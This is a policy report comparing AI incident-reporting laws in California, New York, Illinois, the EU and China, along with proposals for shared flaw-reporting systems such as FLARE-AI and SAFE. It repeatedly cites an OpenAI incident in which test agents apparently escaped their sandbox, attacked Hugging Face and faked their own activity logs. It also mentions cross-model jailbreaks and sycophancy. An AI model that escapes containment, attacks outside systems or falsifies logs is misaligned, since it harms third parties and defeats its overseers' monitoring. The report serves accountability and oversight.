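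A malicious agent could also pretend to be a human visitor, since humans need no identifier. To stop this, a website would have to make visitors prove they are human, so ordinary readers would lose some privacy because of other people's agents. A site such as GitHub could check only accounts that publish or change something. Most readers would then not be checked, but a new volunteer would have to pass a check before proposing a first correction.

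## Laws that require incident reports: California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the state. But state officials say OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack fell below the law's threshold.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has its own deadlines. These laws set out when a company must report an incident to a government, but they do much less for an outsider who reports one to the company. China, by contrast, requires companies to tell people the outcome of their complaints.

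### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | What starts the clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
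| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, by the governor's account | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
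| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 2 for critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. All such developers must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before can be fined under the act. For them, the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

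Whether New York's 72-hour limit is much stricter depends on when the 72 hours begin. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, they began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final deal that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred, which can be weeks after a company learns of the problem.

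Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same model but also requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, which no state had required before. These audits could help outsiders more than a deadline would if auditors check company inboxes for reports that nobody opened.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply. It was due to apply from August 2026. But in May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules that define most high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices until August 2028. Article 73 will have little effect until those rules apply.

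The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models matters more for now. Companies can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured;
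- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific actions by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

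Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, then listed the thresholds as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries and a billion dollars. Her list left out deception, which requires no injury or damage.

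California's law excludes deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover that test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* incorrectly reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI therefore arguably should have reported the attack. About two weeks after the hearing, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the false logs helped the agents escape OpenAI's monitoring, the remaining question is whether the logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services has not accepted this argument. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make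 every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

The European definitions are wider. Article 73 requires a report for serious harm to even one person's health, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a medical image, an example from the Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025.

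The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, and gives companies five days to report them. This category fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53, though OpenAI could argue that the code does not cover an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it does not appear to have said whether these included the EU's AI Office.

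### Does an unread email count as learning of an incident?

Suppose an AI agent at a town's waterworks ignores its operator's instructions and adds too much chlorine to the water, putting three people in hospital. On 1 March 2028, a doctor who treated them emails the model's developer to explain what happened. The developer's system sends an automatic reply, but nobody opens the email until 29 March. Engineers confirm on 5 April that the model was responsible.

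The developer has lost control of a model and people are injured, so the incident is serious enough for California to require a report. The due date depends on when the developer learned of it:

| Time limit | If delivery counts | If opening the email counts | If only confirmation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California, EU code) | 16 March | 13 April | 20 April |
| 72 hours (New York) | 4 March | 1 April | 8 April |

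If California's 15-day limit starts on delivery and New York's 72-hour limit starts on confirmation, California's expires more than three weeks earlier. A report could therefore be due later in New York than in California, even though New York's limit is shorter.

Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident, but the act doesn't define the word. The developer could argue that no employee knew about the incident before 29 March. The state could answer that the developer had received a clear warning at an address it had published, and that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. No court appears to have decided the question.

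If the agent were still running the waterworks, the developer would have to warn an authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Depending on when the developer discovered it, the warning could be due on 2 March or on 30 March, by which time many more people might be ill.

The Take It Down Act avoids this problem because its 48-hour deadline runs from when a platform receives a valid request, whether or not anyone there has read it.

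The attack on Hugging Face raised the same question in practice. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks. If SB 53 or a 72-hour law had applied to the incident, OpenAI's deadline could have fallen on any of these dates:

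| Possible date of discovery in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool had flagged a hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an OpenAI server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | An alert had shown odd activity in its systems | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

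OpenAI could fairly say that it did not know in June that it had harmed anyone. But in July it knew that agents had escaped their test environment well before it knew what they had done outside it. The reporting deadline could reasonably run from the escape under a law about loss of control, but not under a law about harm to others.

The state is relying mainly on laws far older than SB 53. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

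### The incentive not to look

If the reporting deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and it told the organisations.

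Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. If it had, Anthropic would have had 15 days to report them because it checked its logs, while a competitor that did not check would have had no deadline.

Counting the deadline from the incident itself would create a different problem, because a company that found a three-month-old incident in its logs would already be late and might prefer not to report it. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as requiring reports within 15 days "of the incident", but the final law doesn't set the deadline that way.

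US health privacy rules offer a better model. They treat a data breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, the developer in the waterworks example might get a day or two to read the doctor's email, but not four weeks. A company that found an old incident through a voluntary search could still report on time if nobody had warned it earlier.

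Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the reporting deadline can also start running when the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. In the example, that organisation is the waterworks, which presumably knew before the doctor did. The Act also requires the organisation to tell the provider immediately and, if it can't reach the provider, to report to the authorities itself. This is a rare case of a law that covers what happens when a company doesn't answer. But the duty falls on organisations that use the system, so it would not apply to the doctor.

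### California's reporting portal for the public

The doctor could also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. The reporting portal is running, and the office links to it on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where it says that reports are confidential.

The law prescribes four questions for the form:

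1. When did the incident happen?
2. Why does it qualify as a critical safety incident?
3. What happened, in a short and plain statement?
4. Was the incident associated with the developer's internal use of a model?

The doctor could easily answer the first and third questions. The second requires some knowledge of the statute. Outsiders often can't answer the fourth; Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have answered it in mid-July.

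SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. The law doesn't require the office to acknowledge a report, tell the sender what it decided or contact the developer. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include companies that might be harmed next.

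It makes sense for the office to have some discretion, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and a public form could fill up with complaints about wrong answers and lost subscriptions. But the office could quickly triage every submission without investigating them all. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make, and Snow said in August that the office was writing its procedures.

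Nobody outside the state government knows how many people have used the portal. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in, he said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but did not give a number. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Companies could be complying even if no reports have come in, because the thresholds are so high that there may have been nothing to report.

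The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain anonymous totals of the incidents the office has reviewed. Reports from the public that staff don't review need not be counted, so the summary could show none even if the public sent hundreds. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to check.

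The portal could still help someone whom a company is ignoring. If the office forwarded the doctor's report to the developer on 2 March and asked for a reply, the developer could hardly claim on 29 March that it had just discovered the incident. SB 53 allows the office to do this but doesn't require it.

### What SB 53 requires from the company's own inbox

Whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with it. An email address would probably satisfy this. The law doesn't require the company to read the messages, reply to them or keep them.

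A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and must update them every month on its investigation and what it has done. OpenAI would have to send these updates to such an employee who reported a catastrophic risk, but would not have to reply to someone at Hugging Face who reported the same risk. Companies are already building the system that sends these updates, so extending it to credible outside reports should not be very hard, although they would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

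A developer could also make a binding commitment of its own under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. California can fine them for breaking it. If a company's framework said that a person would read every outside report of such an incident within 24 hours, the state could fine the company for failing to do so. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

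### Complaints under the EU's rules

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the victim or show that the incident passed a threshold. Article 85 is broader than California's portal, but it covers only breaches of the act, and an AI system can injure someone even if its provider has broken no rule. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to respond.

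The code of practice deals with reports to the company more directly, by committing signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media posts and incident databases. A company that does this would struggle to claim it was unaware of an incident reported in a national newspaper, so the code acts partly as a duty to look.

Signatories also commit to telling users and other third parties about any existing direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or to the authorities. The code doesn't require a company to open such a channel, or to reply to anyone who uses it.

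A signatory that does report an incident must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, then send a final report within 60 days. The AI Office will therefore know far more about how quickly the company responded than the person who first told the company about the problem.

### China's duty to answer

Article 15 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to give the public an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the result. The Measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they would apply to a chatbot but probably not to the agent at the waterworks.

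The measures don't set the length of the time limit. A company could promise an answer in two days or in 30 and would comply either way if it kept the promise. Still, a published limit gives complainants a date when they can stop waiting and go to a regulator, which Jane Doe didn't have when she wrote to OpenAI.

Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If they find someone using the service for illegal activity, they must act against the user, such as by limiting or suspending the account, and must keep records and report the activity to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and can impose heavier penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws.

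These duties have a serious drawback because illegal content in China includes political speech that other countries protect. A complaint channel that helps a victim of harassment also helps people inform on government critics. A democracy could copy the published time limits and the duty to reply without copying the list of banned content. It would also need to find out whether the time limits work, since there don't appear to be any public figures on how often Chinese providers meet them.

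### Jane Doe's email under each law

OpenAI acknowledged Doe's report but never followed up with her. Her case is a useful test of these laws if we suppose that all of them had been in force and had applied to it.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have to tell a government? | Would it have to tell Doe the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | No |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | Probably not |
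| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, because an ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system | No |
| EU code of practice | Possibly | No |
| China | Yes, if it found that the user was breaking the law | Yes, within its published time |

The American laws focus on catastrophes, so they do not cover a man using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. Because SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to critical safety incidents, it would not have helped after the death threats or required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

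Under the code of practice, whether OpenAI had to file a report depends on the harm to Doe's health. Serious harm to mental health can count, and she described severe distress, but OpenAI could dispute how serious it was and whether its model had contributed. Even if OpenAI had to report to the AI Office within 15 days, doing so would not have closed the man's account.

Chinese law comes closest to what Doe needed. Under it, OpenAI would have had to answer her by a known date and act against the user if it concluded that he was breaking the law, though it could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

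SB 53 is meant to inform the state about rare disasters, so this evidence doesn't show that it has failed. A legislator who wants companies to answer people like Doe will need a separate rule.

### Is 15 days too long?

Companies have good reasons to want time before reporting an incident. Early accounts are often wrong, and a report from Hugging Face or OpenAI before they compared evidence on 20 July could have misled investigators.

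The people who understand an incident are also the ones trying to stop it. If OpenAI's engineers had spent part of 19 July with lawyers drafting a statement to the state, the agents might have run longer.

These are arguments against demanding a full explanation quickly. Staged reporting largely avoids the problem by letting a company send a short notice first and the explanation later. California's form requires only four answers, which someone outside the response team could write in an hour. SB 53 lets the developer amend its report when it learns more, Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the code of practice sets a separate schedule for updates.

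A stronger objection is that short deadlines produce too many reports, as critics fear Canada's Bill C-34 would. Staged reporting adds to the problem because the first notice takes little effort to file, and regulators could then miss the serious cases. California's high thresholds prevent that, but they also exclude the Hugging Face attack. A lower threshold with quick triage would probably work better if the state hired enough people to do it.

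If OpenAI's discovery on 5 July had been reportable, a 72-hour notice would have been due on 8 July, the day before the agents' first recorded action against Hugging Face. A 15-day notice would have been due on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July, so a regulator that received the 72-hour notice could have asked what had changed since the agents took over the server.

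Early notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it or warn someone who can, so it might not have protected Hugging Face. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, and on 8 July nobody knew who the target would be.

### Pressure to change California's law

There have been calls to go further than SB 53. Arnold and Llerena argue on the legal site Lawfare that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for California's rules to go beyond reporting. Bauer-Kahan said in August that the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from reports under SB 53.

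She promised at a hearing on 27 October to bring a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returns, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

Two small amendments could help outsiders a lot. The legislature could define discovery to include receiving a warning that a diligent company would have read, and it could require the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from the public and forward credible ones to the developer. Neither change would need a new agency, and both would make it harder for a company to gain time by not reading its email.

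## Proposals for shared reporting systems: FLARE-AI and a national incident hub

California's portal collects reports from the public, but the state doesn't have to pass them on to the company concerned. Several groups have proposed shared systems that would send reports to the companies. The most developed is FLARE-AI, a website that opened as a demo in July 2026 and is meant to send the same report to every company and organisation that needs it. Other proposals would have the US government or an industry group collect reports.

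Shared systems are most useful for flaws that affect many companies' models. None of the proposals would require companies to reply to people who report problems, so they would have done little for Jane Doe.

### One flaw, a dozen forms

A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, because companies train their models on similar data and build them in similar ways. A researcher who finds one may therefore need to warn a dozen companies, each with its own form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that this could take a day or more.

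Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and 33 co-authors described the problem in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In a summary of that paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email a developer and never see the flaw mentioned again, or shame the company on social media. Longpre says neither approach ensures a fix.

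The paper's first proposal is a standard report that any company could use. It would name the system, give the time, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. If the flaw is a harmful reply, the researcher should also measure how often it appears. A screenshot shows only that the reply appeared once. If it appears in 12 of 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 10%, and the company can test later whether a fix has lowered it.

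Longpre and his co-authors also ask companies to open reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, with safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules. They say researchers should be able to correspond anonymously with the company while it works on the flaw, and they consider a plain email address inadequate for this.

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would forward each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that might need to act, then publish the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle companies' requests to extend it. Stanford HAI describes it as a public clearinghouse that would also show what developers had done about each flaw. In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot with partners, but no such centre appears to have opened.

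### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI puts the standard report into practice and is meant to do some of the centre's forwarding. A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions appear next.
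3. The reporter fills in six required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. Optional questions can bring the total to 30.
4. The website suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. The reporter can change the selection.
5. The reporter downloads the finished report, sends it through the website, or does both.

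The optional fields include the reporter's country and a session identifier, which helps a company find the conversation in its logs. Reporters can choose "unknown" if they can't identify the model, as Hugging Face couldn't in mid-July. They can also stay anonymous, though the company then can't ask them questions.

The website produces the report in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links between the pieces. A company's software can then match a report about a particular model to the company's own product and send it to the right team, without an employee copying details from an email.

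If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the website stops the normal process and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone trying to report it. Only one of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this in its form.

This protects the reporter and the recipients, but it can leave the developer uninformed. Someone who found an illegal image from Grok would be sent to a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and xAI would not receive a report through FLARE-AI. Some experts suggested a second, restricted report that would name the model and flag the risk without describing the material. The developer would then know where to look, and nothing illegal would be spread.

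### What the existing systems ask for

A report written for one of the 12 surveyed systems is hard to reuse for another because their forms differ greatly in length and only three accept anonymous reports.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, security form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
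| Google, AI security form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or soon will. Recipients of these reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, since attackers may already know about a published flaw. The study also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

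The researchers showed prototypes to experts between June and August 2025, and security researchers tested them on real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form and companies wanted more detail, so optional questions appear only when relevant.

The form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, because academics pointed out that sycophancy can seem minor to each user but be serious across millions of them. This change would have helped with the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic.

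The experts came from AI companies, universities, bug bounty platforms, incident databases and policy groups, mostly in North America and Europe. The list includes Thorn, a child safety organisation, but no police force or emergency service. FLARE-AI may therefore suit people who study AI systems better than people suddenly harmed by one.

### How much of the routing works

When the website opened on 1 July 2026, it could prepare a report for many recipients but deliver it to only a few. Zhu and colleagues did not name these few, but wrote that the organisations had agreed to receive reports and that the team was working on connections to others. For all other recipients, the website produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that reporters had to download and send themselves.

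Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one publicly known connection, to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports with software vendors. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it is justified, contact the affected companies. They can also look for the same weakness in products the reporter never tested.

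As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have announced that full routing works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations have promised to connect to the system. But no company appears to have promised to answer a FLARE-AI report within a set time.

### Designs for a national system

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that the United States combine three kinds of incident report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report through their own accessible channel. All reports would go to an independent body, and a single set of minimum rules would keep the data comparable. A separate board would investigate serious incidents, as happens after transport accidents.

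In *Message Incoming* (2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues preferred a purely voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't punish companies. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Anyone could report, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. To encourage companies to take part, the hub might give those that contributed earlier or fuller access to other reports.

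The hub's staff could follow up credible reports and alert other government agencies, which would be useful if an employee reported that their company was hiding a dangerous capability. But a voluntary hub could miss the companies with the most to hide. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that systems usually aim either to learn from accidents or to hold someone accountable, not both. A company is less likely to admit a mistake to a regulator that can fine it. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. CSET's plan could fit this advice if it kept voluntary reports from the officials who enforce mandatory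 reporting.

Wei and Heim also list what an organisation can do after it receives a report: share the information, publish it, carry out an audit or take regulatory action. The list doesn't include a reply to the reporter, which is what Doe was waiting for, though that omission is understandable in a study of how governments collect data.

Congress is considering a narrower plan. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in June 2026, and some of FLARE-AI's developers advised on it, according to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). Ross's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026), would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI flaws and either set up a national database or adapt an existing one.

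For incidents, as opposed to flaws, the bill requires NIST only to bring people together to consider a tracking system and assess whether it would be worth the cost. It lists companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies among those who might share information, but not individual members of the public. It doesn't require developers to answer reports. The bill does not appear to have become law.

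### What the aviation and medical systems do

Most of these designs borrow from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency, NASA, runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so workers can report a mistake without confessing directly to the agency that could punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

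NASA's reporting system is for learning after the event. A pilot with an engine on fire radios air traffic control and may write to NASA later. A national AI hub modelled on it could work well and still not help a dispatcher who needs a Waymo car moved out of an ambulance's way.

Aviation also shows the value of having several reporting routes. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's database. One main system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff sent 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported.

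Outsiders can notice medical incidents that professionals miss. In one emergency department that Wei and Heim cite, health workers identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families identified others. MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, has different forms for different kinds of reporter.

AI laws could also copy part of the rules behind MedWatch. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of first receiving the information, even if it came from a patient, so the company can't gain time by leaving the report unread, as a developer might under California's law. The company doesn't have to send the patient a decision.

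### Promises by companies and governments

The Hugging Face attack prompted companies to propose their own system. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the plan.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines. A member whose AI agent got into someone else's system would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate, and report on its repairs within 90 days. Members would have to report even if they had believed the agent was in a simulation.

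If OpenAI had been a member in July, its first report to SAFE would have been due on 24 July, four business days after it learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, so the deadline would not have made it act faster. The requirement to keep detailed records might have helped more, because SAFE's staff could have compared evidence from both companies. But Hugging Face would have needed to send its evidence soon after the intrusion ended on 13 July. A report sent four business days later would have arrived on Friday 17 July, only three days before the companies made the connection themselves.

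SAFE's draft gives companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that companies wanted to share anyway, but few had yet needed to report anything embarrassing under the plan. SAFE does not appear to have begun taking reports.

Some governments have made a looser promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November with ten companies and several non-profits, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed.

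*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. An alert would also have to come from someone who knew what had happened, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI fully understood the July attack until 20 July.

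### When a central inbox saves time

A central inbox adds a step if its staff must check each report before the company sees it. FLARE-AI can avoid this step by sending reports directly to the developers that reporters select, but one careless report can then take up time at a dozen companies.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that such systems can receive a flood of reports, many of them minor. The experience of curl's maintainer, Stenberg, suggests that better reports won't solve this. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that each report takes hours or days to assess and that good ones take longer than bad ones. He also gets duplicates from people who run the same AI tools.

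Whether a central check saves work depends on how many companies a report concerns. Let *k* be that number and *g* the share of reports that are genuine. If every company checks every report, each report needs *k* checks. If a central team checks it first and forwards only the genuine ones, the average is 1 + *gk*. The central team therefore saves work when

1 + *gk* < *k*, which means *g* < 1 − 1/*k*

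Suppose 100 reports arrive in a week, each concerning 12 companies, and 5% are genuine. If each company checked every report, they would make 1,200 checks in total. If a central team checked the reports first and forwarded only the genuine ones, the total would fall to 160. At two hours a check, this would reduce the staff needed from 60 full-time workers to eight. With 12 companies, a central team saves work unless more than 92% of the reports are genuine.

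A central check saves no work when a report concerns only one company, as with Doe's complaint about one ChatGPT account and the dispatchers' calls about Waymo cars. Such reports should go straight to the company, with a copy to a regulator if the company might ignore them. A central team is much better suited to handling reports of a jailbreak that works on a dozen models.

The calculation assumes that the central team makes no mistakes and spends as long on each report as a company would. It also counts hours of work but leaves out days of delay. A reporter can reduce the delay by writing immediately to the company whose product is causing harm and letting CERT/CC find the others.

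Forwarding a report widely also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of 12 leaks it is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and that people could misuse the forwarding system. They respond that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters choose who receives their reports. Developers would get the full technical details, and public databases would get less. The proposed coordination centre would also delay publication so companies have time to fix the flaw.

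Not storing reports protects the people who file them, but it makes companies' responses harder to measure. If FLARE-AI doesn't record when it delivered a report, it can't later show that the company ignored the report. It could keep the date and the recipient's name and delete everything else, much as Google Project Zero announces that it has filed a report without revealing the flaw.

### Who would have to answer

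| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would require of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Apparently not set up | No reply, though the centre would eventually publish flaws |
| FLARE-AI | Demo | Nothing |
| CSET's mixed system | Proposal | Report certain incidents to an independent body |
| Federation of American Scientists' hub | Proposal | Nothing |
| H.R. 9333 | Bill | Nothing |
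| SAFE | Draft | Tell affected organisations as soon as possible and report to SAFE |
| Paris Call | Signed | Share alerts, with no deadline |

SAFE comes closest to helping an outsider, because its members would have to contact an organisation that their agents had harmed. But that duty is triggered by what a member knows about its own agents, and does not clearly cover a victim who writes to the company first. The proposed rules also concern security incidents, so they would probably not apply to a stalking complaint.

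If companies had to answer every report, they would spend time replying to spam, and many would probably send automatic messages to meet the deadline. They might also refuse to join a voluntary system with this requirement. A narrower promise would avoid most of these problems. For example, companies could agree to give a decision within ten working days on any report that CERT/CC had checked and forwarded.

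FLARE-AI's technical design already provides for status updates from companies to reporters. A company that joined could use them to show when it had opened a report, reproduced the flaw and finished a fix, but companies would have to agree to do this.
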